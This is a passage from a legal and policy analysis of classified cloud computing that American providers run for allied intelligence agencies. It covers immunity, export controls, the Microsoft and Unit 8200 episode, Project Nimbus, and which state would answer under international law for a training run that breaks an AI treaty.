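International law also generally prevents a court from seizing another state's military property, and American law has a similar rule for foreign military property in the United States. If the Australian government owns the servers, an American creditor with an unpaid judgment could not take them even if they were in Virginia. If Amazon owns them, the protection is less certain, because the agency may own only the data. The servers' location in Australia protects them better than this immunity does, because American courts cannot seize anything there.

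Immunity for property doesn't automatically cover information about it. In *Argentina v. NML Capital* (2014), an investment fund with unpaid judgments against Argentina asked two banks for records of the country's assets worldwide. The US Supreme Court ruled that the American immunity statute did not block the request, though judges could still limit such requests out of respect for other governments. By the same reasoning, immunity might protect an ally's servers from seizure without protecting Amazon's records of how many there are.

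The law on criminal orders is less settled. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the immunity statute does not apply to criminal cases, so a government resisting a warrant would have to rely on older principles that judges developed case by case. A dispute between close allies would probably go to diplomats before any judge ruled on it.

### Chips, parts and sanctions

American export controls reach the cloud's hardware because they apply to American goods wherever they are, and to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. They cover Nvidia's chips, although a Taiwanese company makes most of them. A buyer may need permission from the US Commerce Department to send a chip to another country, or even to pass it to another user in the same country. When Australia announced its cloud in 2024, Nvidia's H100 chip could go to Britain or Australia without a licence, unless the buyer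 or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under an arms embargo.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made headquarters matter much more. The Biden administration divided the world into three groups and treated the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Australia and Japan, most favourably. To get chips without a licence, a company had to be located in one of these countries and have its headquarters in one. Amazon could have supplied a London data centre with chips without a licence, while a company from the United Arab Emirates would have needed one for the same building unless the order was small.

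The rule also offered large cloud companies a general authorisation to build abroad. To use it, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies together. No more than 7% could be in any single country outside that group. Amazon would have had to count its chips by country to show it met these limits. If it owned the chips in the Australian cloud, it would presumably have had to include them.

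This rule is the closest any government has come to the kind of accounting by headquarters that a treaty might use, but it never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply. It said the rule burdened American companies and insulted the countries in the second group.

Export controls are strongest before a chip leaves the factory. Once the chip is in a secret cloud, Washington can threaten to withhold the next shipment or forbid Americans to service the equipment, but it cannot use an export licence to see what the chip is computing.

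Sanctions give the president a quicker way to stop a service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had not stopped its services to the court itself. Washington seems very unlikely to sanction British or Australian intelligence, because its own agencies rely on them. But "fully sovereign" should mean that the customer is safe even if relations deteriorate, and American law doesn't guarantee that.

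### How much foreign computing do American companies run?

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a foreign company's nationality could matter. They searched for public information on 193 countries and found 775 data-centre projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The projects, some built and some only planned, included supercomputers and clouds and involved about $360 billion of investment.

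The researchers began in 2024 by asking an AI-assisted search engine a standard question about each country's "sovereign compute projects". Where that found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked all the information by hand and recorded 26 variables for each project. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Because few projects disclosed their chips, they used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

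| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies accounted for fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of the investment, so their projects were much larger than average. The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects or 36% of the investment, partly because some planned data centres had not yet named one. The American share of investment could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about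 75% of the investment.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing power. They start with an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. This mixes two measures, because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscalers' capacity and the 48% from investment in a sample of announced projects. They call the result an initial estimate, and it is too rough to treat as much more than that. It could also be too high because China is secretive about its data centres.

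The study can't show how much classified computing American companies run. It relies on news reports, government announcements and industry publications, and the researchers note that some governments deliberately underreport sensitive projects. A search of this kind could find Australia's cloud, which had a public price and a named supplier, but Britain's government has never named its supplier. Even a complete list of operators would leave out the facts that matter most for a secret site, namely who holds the encryption keys and whether the company's headquarters can see inside.

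The study suggests that Washington has wider influence through chips than through operators. Every AI project for which the researchers had chip information used American-designed chips, including projects that no American company ran. The researchers also expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries before using its claims over operators.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

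In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from an allied intelligence agency, the Israeli military's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Like the Norwegian example, this real case involved three states, with an Israeli customer, an American company and data reportedly held in the Netherlands.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, recounts findings by the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. From 2022, Unit 8200 used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It had concluded that its own systems could not handle a whole population's calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The system was reportedly built to analyse millions of calls a day.

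In May 2025, after an internal review of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said it believed it had kept to its human rights commitments. The Guardian published its report on 6 August. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from an independent technical consultant, and pointed out that its standard terms prohibited the type of use the Guardian had reported.

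On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity, continued. Smith described this as the company's own decision under its terms of service and mentioned no order from the American or Dutch government.

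The investigators relied on Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records, and never opened the customer's files. The records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

A provider can tell from its billing records roughly how much computing a foreign agency uses and which services it buys, which would help to check a declaration of capacity under an AI treaty. But those records would not reliably distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, and Microsoft investigated properly only after journalists with inside sources pushed it to.

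The cut-off did limited damage. Israeli military officials told the press that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that operations did not suffer. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved the data out of the Netherlands, reportedly to AWS, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. The unit had 50 days between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement, and moving 11,500 terabytes over a dedicated connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 11 days. One company's rules do little to constrain a customer that can switch providers faster than the company can investigate.

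Microsoft completed the investigation in June 2026. The findings matched those of September 2025, and the company still had not examined the contents of the military data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. Microsoft promised to apply stricter checks before making deals with security agencies and to review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some markets outside the United States.

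The promise about clearances is directly relevant to Britain and Australia. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between Microsoft and the Israeli military after the 7 October 2023 attack. Several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. The head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers left the company.

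AWS's cleared employees in Australia will also owe secrecy to the customer. If they are Australians who came from the Signals Directorate, as would be natural for such a job, headquarters may learn only what the agency wants it to know. An American court might find that the parent company has complete legal control of its subsidiary even if the parent knows very little about what the subsidiary's staff are doing.

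### Project Nimbus

Israel had tried to protect itself against this kind of cut-off in Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide its government with cloud computing and AI. Misbar's *‘Wink Mechanism’ Israeli Tactic Using Google and Amazon Sidestep Legal Orders* (2025) describes leaked finance ministry documents, obtained by the Guardian, that included the final contract. Israel made two strict demands.

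One condition was that the companies must not restrict how Israel uses their products. According to Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, they agreed to disregard their own terms of service to get the contract. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft was the only one of the three large cloud companies without a special agreement with the Israeli government and defence ministry, which may help explain why it was free to act.

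Israel's other demand was for a warning when a foreign court ordered the company to hand over its data, even if the court forbade the company to tell the customer. The Wire's *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink* describes the reported code, in which the company would pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the dialling code of the country that had demanded the data. An American order (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and an Italian order (+39) would mean 3,900. The contract called these payments "special compensation". Google and Amazon have both denied evading any legal obligations.

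If the reports are accurate, Israel's negotiators did not believe a contract could keep their data from American courts, so they settled for finding out when it was handed over. Australian officials, dealing with one of the same companies three years later, told the public that the American law did not apply. Australia may have negotiated better terms or relied on isolation and encryption, but it has not published the contract.

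A clause like the first one would also be a problem under an AI agreement. The company could not stop a training run that broke the treaty without breaching its contract, unless its home state passed a law overriding the contract. The contract would bind Amazon but not the US government, so Congress could still prohibit American companies from supporting forbidden training runs. Amazon would then have to choose between a lawsuit from its customer and prosecution at home, and it would almost certainly choose the lawsuit.

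Berger argues that companies now have "kill switches" over state surveillance and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in their use. He also expects security agencies to become warier of foreign providers if companies use the switches often. Congress could make the agencies even warier by giving itself the same power.

### How different is an isolated cloud?

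Azure in the Netherlands was a commercial cloud that Microsoft ran over the network. In a secret cloud of the kind Australia has described, the links between sites carry only the cloud's own traffic, so no one outside, including Amazon's headquarters, could log in. That removes the quickest ways to look in or cut the customer off.

Encryption adds a second barrier. Files on a cloud's disks are normally encrypted and cannot be read without a key. A court can order the provider to unlock the files if the provider runs the key service, but the provider cannot do so alone if the agency keeps the master key in its own tamper-resistant device. In most systems, though, the processors must work on unencrypted data, so someone who controls the underlying software could in principle copy it from memory during a calculation. In an isolated cloud, that person would still have to get the copy out of the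 building.

The most plausible way in is through updates, because AWS will keep supplying new software. The code usually crosses the air gap through a one-way link or on storage devices that staff carry in after checks. The agency can test each update, but it could not realistically read every line. An American government that wanted to spy on the cloud or disable it might try to hide malicious code in an update. There is no evidence that it has done so, and if such an attempt were discovered, Amazon would lose its business with every allied intelligence service.

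The table compares the two kinds of cloud.

| What the provider could do | Ordinary cloud, provider holds the keys | Isolated cloud, agency holds the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Read stored files | Yes | Not without tampering |
| Count the chips | Yes | Yes, if it supplies or maintains them |
| See how much the customer uses | Yes, from billing | Only if the agency shares the figures |
| Switch off the service from headquarters | Yes, within minutes | No |
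| Stop sending updates and spare parts | Yes | Yes, but the effect is slow |

Public figures allow a rough estimate of how slowly the chips would fail. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, about 9% would fail in a year. At that rate, a cluster of 650 would lose about 60 in its first year without replacements, and the real number would be lower because a restart fixes many faults. An agency could still finish a 90-day training run long after Amazon had stopped helping. Missing security updates would matter less than in a connected cloud, though new AI software might not run on an old system.

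Refusing to supply parts would therefore be a poor way to stop a forbidden training run, but it could hurt an agency that planned to use the cloud for ten years. The effect would also depend on the contract. Australia could have required Amazon to keep spare parts in the country and to leave behind everything needed to run the system, and a careful buyer would have required both.

Washington might be able to get the information for a register without reaching into the cloud. If Amazon's parent buys the chips from Nvidia and ships them to Australia, its American records will give their number, type and destination. An American law could require it to report those details. The records would miss any chips that Australia bought through someone else, and they would be wrong as soon as the agencies moved chips between sites without telling Amazon.

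## Who answers if the workload breaks the treaty?

Washington's power over Amazon does not by itself make the United States responsible for what a British agency does with Amazon's machines. To decide which state is responsible, lawyers would start from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's members, who worked on these rules for more than four decades.

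The Articles are not a treaty. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, some lawyers regard them as soft law, which guides states without binding them, and others as customary law, which binds every state. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has treated several of the relevant Articles as custom, so a government would gain little by dismissing them.

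A treaty has to supply the obligation, because the Articles themselves don't limit AI or anything else. The Articles then help a court work out which state has broken that obligation and what that state must do next.

Suppose Britain, the United States and China have joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the strict draft by Scher and colleagues. GCHQ trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 650 H100s that Amazon maintains in Britain. The run takes 90 days at the speed assumed earlier.

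### Britain's breach

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. China would not have to show that the model had harmed anyone or that Britain meant any harm, unless the treaty made harm or intent part of the offence.

GCHQ's conduct is easy to attribute to the United Kingdom. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and GCHQ is plainly an organ of the British state. Working on rented machines doesn't change this, because even a commercial contract signed by an organ is an act of the state. Parliament couldn't change it by declaring GCHQ independent of the government, because a state can't escape responsibility for a body that really acts as its organ by denying it that status in domestic law.

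Whether a state has broken the treaty depends on the treaty's wording and on when its agency exceeded the limit. In the 1990s the ICJ ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by diverting the Danube away from a joint project with Hungary. Construction had taken almost a year, but the court dated the breach from the damming of the river, because Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the plan until then. By the same reasoning, buying chips and collecting data would only be preparation. GCHQ's run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about 45 days, and Britain could argue that it had broken no ban before then. If the treaty also required notice of large runs, this argument would help Britain much less, because it would have broken that duty on the first day.

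The agency might instead split the training into smaller runs. If the treaty banned any series of runs that together exceeded the limit, Article 15 would date the breach from the first run once the total passed the limit. Under Article 13, Britain can breach the treaty only if it is already bound by it when it acts, so training that finished before the treaty took effect would not be a breach. Using the model afterwards could be a breach if the treaty restricted use as well as training.

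If the treaty obliged Britain to report the run, Britain could not plead that the Official Secrets Act required secrecy, because under Article 3 domestic law cannot make an internationally wrongful act lawful. Britain also could not blame a rogue team. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible even if the officers had acted outside their authority, because they had used their official status and the means that came with it. The same rule, now in Article 7, would make Britain responsible if GCHQ engineers used their official access to train a model against orders.

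Britain would have to answer for the breach by stopping the run if it was still going, giving assurances against a repeat if the circumstances called for them, and repairing the damage. Deleting the model would be an obvious remedy, although it would be hard to prove that Britain had kept no copy. Article 48 lets any party demand these things when the obligation protects a common interest of the group, so China could complain even if the breach had not injured it.

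Britain might worry more about the law of treaties, which the Articles do not cover. A serious enough breach can entitle other parties to suspend a treaty. If China responded by lifting its own limits, Britain would lose far more than it gained from one model.

### When Amazon acts for Britain

International law generally does not attribute private conduct to a state. The International Law Commission rejected holding a state responsible for every company incorporated there, in part because that would ignore the independence of people and companies that act on their own account. Amazon's work is therefore not attributable to the United States merely because the company is American, or to Britain merely because the machines are there.

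Britain already answers for GCHQ, so this rule isn't needed for a run that GCHQ itself ordered and carried out. It matters if Amazon's staff did the work and GCHQ denies having asked for it.

Under Article 8, a company's conduct counts as a state's if the company acts on that state's instructions, or under its direction or control. If GCHQ told Amazon's cleared engineers to join the racks into one cluster and start the forbidden run, their work would count as Britain's. If GCHQ asked only for ordinary maintenance and the engineers used idle chips to train a model for themselves, Britain would have a good defence. A state that gives outsiders lawful instructions generally isn't responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. The defence would fail if GCHQ had effective control of the operation in which the engineers trained the model.

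Article 5 covers companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary gives the example of private prison guards with powers of detention. It also says that a railway company's use of police powers counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. Storing files and replacing chips looks more like selling tickets, and a contract to buy computing probably gives the company no public powers. If British law authorised Amazon's staff to intercept communications, only the interceptions would count as Britain's conduct.

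A state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities then approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that these decisions made it an act of the Iranian state. Article 11 is based partly on that case. If Amazon's engineers trained a forbidden model on their own initiative and British ministers knowingly took it over as a government project, Britain would probably have adopted the engineers' conduct. Praise from a minister would not by itself amount to adoption.

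### When Amazon acts for the United States

China might prefer to blame Washington, but it would have to rely on Article 8. The leading precedent is the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had funded and supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the contras' abuses in general. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened, and heavy subsidies were not enough to prove it.

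The International Court of Justice applied the same test two decades later in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually known as the *Bosnian Genocide* case. Bosnian Serb forces, which Serbia had paid and supplied, murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found that these forces were not so completely dependent on Serbia that they could be treated as its organs. It also found no proof that Serbia had directed the massacre or had effective control of it, so it held that the killings were not Serbia's own acts.

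The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test, "overall control", in the *Tadić* case of 1999. It was enough for a state to help plan and supervise an armed group's operations in general, without directing each one. The ICJ declined to use that test to decide which state was responsible for an act. The looser test would probably not help China much anyway, because even the tribunal required more than financing and equipment.

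Amazon is far more independent of Washington than the contras were. It sells services to American intelligence agencies and has to obey American courts, but neither fact shows that Washington directed Amazon's help to GCHQ. To show that, China would need something like an order telling Amazon to support this particular run, and Washington's failure to object would not be enough.

The test would cover a different kind of American interference. If an American agency ordered Amazon to hide malicious code in an update, Amazon would be acting on the agency's instructions, so the sabotage would count as America's act. But Britain's complaint would be unrelated to the limit on training.

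Government ownership would not necessarily change the result. When Iran's state-owned oil company seized an American firm's property, a tribunal refused to attribute the seizure to Iran based on ownership alone, because no one had proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. China would benefit from the same rule if a state-owned Chinese cloud company hosted another government's forbidden run. China might therefore hesitate to ask for a rule that made the United States answer for everything Amazon does.

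### Helping and directing

The United States could be responsible for its own conduct even if Amazon's is not attributed to it. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, gives the help with a view to facilitating the act, and was also forbidden to commit it. The help must contribute significantly to the act, but it need not be essential.

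Amazon's ordinary support would not meet these conditions, because it does not come from the American state. American officials would have to act themselves, for example by lending engineers to GCHQ to tune the training code, or by licensing a shipment of chips that they knew was for the forbidden run.

Governments have often accused one another of this kind of assistance. In 1986 American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya, and Libya held Britain partly responsible. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence, so there was no wrongful act to assist. In 1958 West Germany faced a similar accusation when the United States used its airfields during the intervention in Lebanon. West Germany denied that the operation was wrongful, but seems to have accepted that a state does wrong if it offers its territory for another state's unlawful use of force.

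The knowledge requirement would usually protect the United States, because the most important help comes early. Suppose American officials approve a shipment of chips in 2027 for sorting documents, and GCHQ starts its forbidden run in 2029. The United States isn't responsible for the shipment, because the officials didn't know about the run when they approved the chips. It could be liable for help it gave after learning of the run, but GCHQ might not need any by then.

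The law is less clear on what the assisting state must intend. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the International Law Commission's commentary adds that the relevant organ must have intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct. The difference would matter if the United States supplied chips for legitimate intelligence work while knowing that GCHQ would also use them for a banned run. The United States would be liable under the article's text alone, but under the commentary it could reply that it meant to help the intelligence work and not the breach. A court might well infer intent if American officials were certain that the banned run would happen, but a treaty could remove the doubt by making knowledge enough.

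Moynihan (2016) gives practical guidance on this area of law, with examples from armed conflict and counterterrorism, and ends with policies for governments considering whether to help another state. An equivalent precaution for AI would be to ask an ally in writing what a shipment of chips was for. If the ally lied convincingly, its assurance would be good evidence that the United States did not know the chips' real purpose.

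Liability under Article 16 is also limited to the assisting state's own contribution. If the wrongful act would clearly have happened anyway, that state does not have to compensate for the act itself.

Article 17 is harsher because it makes a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act responsible for the whole act, but its test is much harder to meet. The United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, which adds later cases to the commentary, limits "control" to domination over the wrongful conduct and excludes mere oversight or influence. For example, Italian police who broke into a basilica during the German occupation of Rome in 1944 were acting under German control.

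The power to interfere is not enough to make a state responsible for another state's wrong. In the *Brown* case of 1923, an arbitral tribunal refused to hold Britain responsible for a wrong in the South African Republic. Britain had formal authority over the republic at the time but had not used it to intervene in the republic's internal administration. Washington's power to cut off Amazon's chips is weaker, since it gives Washington no authority over GCHQ.

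In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, a case about British surveillance and intelligence from foreign services, the European Court of Human Rights thought Article 17 would be relevant if the state receiving intercepted messages directed or controlled the foreign government that intercepted them. The close cooperation common in the Five Eyes falls well short of direction or control. If Washington ordered GCHQ to train a model the treaty forbids, both states would answer for it, because a state has no defence of "superior orders".

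### Failing to prevent

A state can be responsible for failing to act. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the ICJ. Yugoslavia seems to have laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible for its own failure to warn the ships, because it must have known about the mines.

The court concluded that Albania knew about the mines because evidence showed that it watched the channel closely and that no one could have laid mines there unnoticed. Their presence in Albanian waters was not enough on its own. A state hosting a few thousand AI chips in one of its data centres is less able to know about a forbidden run, because from outside the building it looks much like permitted work.

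*Corfu Channel* is about what a state allows on its own territory, so it gives China little to use against the United States over machines in Britain. A treaty can create a wider duty. The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide, and in the *Bosnian Genocide* case the ICJ applied this duty beyond a state's own territory. It asked how far Serbia could influence the Bosnian Serb forces and whether it had used that influence. Serbia had close ties with them, knew there was a serious danger of genocide, and did nothing. The court held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, although it was not responsible for committing it.

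A duty to prevent normally requires a state to make all reasonable efforts, but not to guarantee success. The International Court of Justice refused to award Bosnia compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because no one had shown that Serbia could have stopped it. If an AI treaty obliged each party to prevent forbidden training wherever it had influence, the United States could therefore be in breach for ignoring strong evidence about GCHQ, yet owe no compensation if no one showed that it could have stopped the training.

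### Poland and the CIA prison

The closest precedent for a foreign intelligence service on a host's soil is the European Court of Human Rights case *Al Nashiri v. Poland*. According to the judgment, the CIA held Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a terrorism suspect, at a secret prison in the village of Stare Kiejkuty from December 2002 to June 2003. The court held Poland liable even though it found, in a passage quoted by the Associated Press, that the interrogations and ill-treatment there were "the exclusive responsibility of the CIA".

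Opinio Juris' *ECHR Rules Against Poland in CIA Black Sites Case* (2014) reproduces the court's central reasoning. Poland had facilitated the programme and made no attempt to stop it. Its officials might not have witnessed the torture, but they must have known the risk was serious, both from their own dealings with the CIA and from public reports about how the United States treated terrorism suspects. The court called Poland's part "acquiescence and connivance". The judgment became final in February 2015, when the court rejected Poland's challenge (Common Dreams, 2015).

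A host state can break its own treaty obligations by assisting a foreign agency whose government never accepted them. Poland was held responsible under the European Convention on Human Rights for assisting a US agency, although the United States has never been a party to the Convention. Similarly, if Finland joined an AI treaty that obliged it to prevent forbidden training on its territory, it would have to act against a forbidden Norwegian training run there, even if Norway had not joined.

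The comparison has limits. Poland had cooperated with the CIA for months, and the danger to the prisoners was widely known. In the earlier example of Norway's rented cluster, Finland would know the machines existed but might have no reason to think their use was forbidden. Even if warned on the first day, it would have only about a week to act. Human rights law is also unusually strict about torture, and a court might not expect a state to do as much to prevent a training run.

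Secrecy caused Poland a further problem. *Judgments Al Nashiri and Abu Zubaydah v Poland* (2014), a press release from the European Court of Human Rights, reports that Poland had also failed in its duty to provide the court with the facilities it needed to examine the two cases. An AI treaty could copy this duty, so that a host that refused to explain what its ally was doing would commit a breach of its own.

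### More than one responsible state

If GCHQ and an American agency planned and carried out a forbidden run together, China could hold either Britain or the United States responsible for the whole of it. Under Article 47, an injured state may pursue each state responsible for the same wrongful act, but it may not recover more than its total loss.

This rule has already affected Britain and Australia. They and New Zealand administered the Pacific island of Nauru under a UN trusteeship, and Nauru later sued only Australia over damage from phosphate mining. Australia objected that the other two should have been in court as well. The ICJ let the case go ahead but left open whether Australia would owe all of the damages or only a share. Australia settled for the full amount of the claim, and Britain and New Zealand agreed to contribute. General international law has no rule that makes each responsible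 state liable for all the damage, though space law has one for some kinds of damage.

China would find it harder to sue the United States for helping Britain if Britain had not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. Under the *Monetary Gold* principle, from a 1954 case, the court will not decide a claim that requires it first to rule on the conduct of an absent state. The United States can be liable for assistance only if Britain broke the treaty, so the court could not decide the claim unless Britain were a party to the case. A claim that Washington had failed to supervise Amazon might avoid this problem if the treaty made poor supervision a breach in itself, whatever GCHQ had done.

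### Three ways to write the ban

The ban's wording could determine whether the United States has to answer for a breach at all. The table compares three possible wordings and assumes that all three states have joined the treaty.

| The treaty provides that each party | Customer state | Host state, if different | Provider's home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shall not train" a forbidden model | In breach when its agency trains one | Not in breach merely because the machines are there | Not in breach merely because its company supplied the machines |
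| "shall not permit" forbidden training "under its jurisdiction or control" | In breach, because it controls its own agency | In breach if it knew or should have known and did not take reasonable steps | Unclear, because it has jurisdiction over the company but not over the agency |
| "shall not assist" forbidden training | Not clearly covered, because training a model yourself is not assisting someone | In breach if its government knowingly offers the site | In breach if its government knowingly helps; the company's help is not enough |

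The wording "shall not train" is the simplest to apply to Britain and Australia, because in both cases the agency that runs the workload belongs to the state that would answer for it. But it places no duty on the cloud company's home state. The United States could know that an American company was supporting a forbidden run and still comply, as long as no American official directed the run or knowingly helped it. Otherwise, the United States would be responsible only if the conditions of Article 16 or 17 were met.

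"Shall not permit" covers both host states and a state's own agencies, though one could argue that a government doesn't "permit" what it does itself. The ICJ dealt with a similar gap in the Genocide Convention, which expressly requires states to prevent genocide but does not expressly forbid them to commit it. *Bosnian genocide case*, a summary of the judgment, quotes the court as saying it would be "paradoxical" if states had to stop others from committing genocide but could commit it through their own organs.

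The weakness of this wording is the word "jurisdiction". China would argue that Amazon is under American jurisdiction, so the United States must not permit it to host the run. The United States would reply that GCHQ is doing the training and that American law does not govern a British intelligence agency. Both readings are reasonable. The negotiators could avoid the dispute by forbidding each party to permit any person or company under its jurisdiction to train a forbidden model or knowingly support the training of one. That would plainly cover Amazon's help.

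A "shall not assist" clause that covers forbidden training by anyone would close a gap in Article 16, which applies only if the state that receives the help commits a wrongful act. If Britain had never joined the treaty, its training run would break no obligation, and the United States could help without becoming liable under Article 16. The clause has to accompany one of the other wordings, however, because by itself it barely restricts the state that does the training.

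The strict draft comes closest to "shall not permit" because it requires states to prevent forbidden development within their "borders and jurisdictions". Its notes on runs that cross borders suggest that Scher and colleagues wanted to cover the company's home state as well. A court would have a stronger basis for this reading if the treaty made it explicit.

A broad wording would strain intelligence cooperation. To show that it had made reasonable efforts, the United States would need to ban companies by law from supporting forbidden runs and to investigate credible warnings. It might also feel bound to ask GCHQ what it was running, which GCHQ would not want to say. Not asking would be easier for everyone until something went wrong. If the United States did take all these steps and GCHQ still hid a forbidden run, Britain alone would be in breach.

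### Changing the default

Under Article 55, states can agree in a treaty on their own conditions for a breach and their own consequences, which replace these default rules where they conflict. The International Law Commission notes that a treaty can even define "the State" differently for its own purposes. The Convention against Torture, for example, covers torture that involves a public official, including through consent or acquiescence, and that test is probably narrower than the ordinary rules of attribution.

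An AI treaty could always make the customer state answer for its workload, even when the workload runs in another country. It could instead treat anything that runs on a company's machines as the conduct of the company's home state. The second rule would make the United States answer for GCHQ's model even if no American knew about it. That would give Washington a strong reason to demand access to its allies' secret clouds or to keep American companies out of them.

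The negotiators would have to make clear whether a special rule replaced the general ones or only added to them. A special rule replaces a general rule on the same subject only if there is a real inconsistency between them, or some sign that the parties meant one to exclude the other. If a treaty provided that "the host state shall be responsible for training on its territory", Finland would answer for Norway's run, but Norway could still be responsible under Article 4 because its own agency did the training. To release Norway, the treaty would have to make the host state "solely" responsible.

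Such a clause could not bind a country that stayed out of the treaty. If the United States did not join, Britain and China could agree that it answered for Amazon's machines, but it would owe them nothing.

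## How have treaties handled one state's military or official property on another's soil?

Armies have long kept weapons on their allies' territory, so arms control negotiators have had to decide who reports such weapons, who lets inspectors in and who answers for a violation. The treaties on chemical weapons, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe each dealt with this differently. Since 2017 a few governments have made agreements to protect their own computers in foreign data centres. Those computers are physically more like a secret cloud than weapons are, but the agreements have nothing to do with arms control.

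### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now binds nearly every country. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do. Its *Article III* gives each state 30 days after joining to declare any chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses", and any in a place "under its jurisdiction or control". Either condition is enough, so if one country's chemical shells are in another country's depot, both countries must declare them.

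There is an exception for places such as foreign military bases. If another state owns and possesses the weapons and controls the place where they are, the host makes a separate report. According to the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, this report should contain everything a full declaration would. The host is responsible for arranging with the other state for the declarations to be made, and must explain why if it can't.

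According to an article-by-article analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the exception exists because a host may be unable, for legal or political reasons, to find out what is inside a foreign base. The analysis stresses that the exception applies only if the other state owns the weapons, possesses them and controls the place where they are kept. If that state has joined the convention, it must still make its own full declaration.

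If an AI treaty copied this wording for chips, Finland would have to declare those in the earlier example of Norway's rented cluster, because the data centre is a place under Finland's jurisdiction. The exception wouldn't apply, because an American company owns the chips and the building isn't a Norwegian base. Norway might have to declare them too, if renting a machine counts as possessing it. The convention doesn't define possession, and a definition was rarely needed for shells.

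The convention's wording is clearer about the United States. It refers to *places* under a state's jurisdiction, and US legal power over an American company doesn't make a building in Finland or Britain an American place. The strict draft by Scher and colleagues does not define "jurisdiction", and adding the word "place" to it would remove most of the doubt about Amazon's machines abroad.

One party can also own something while another possesses it, as routinely happens when computers are rented. In 2013 Syria agreed to let other countries remove its most dangerous chemicals and destroy them. The OPCW's Executive Council recorded that Syria would still own the chemicals after they left, but would no longer have possession, jurisdiction or control.

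The convention also requires someone to get rid of the weapons. A host must make the "fullest efforts" to have another state's weapons removed within a year. If they remain after that, the host must destroy them, though it can ask for help, and an owner that has joined the convention is also responsible. The United States had removed the best-known foreign stockpile in Europe, its chemical shells in West Germany, in 1990, before the convention took effect.

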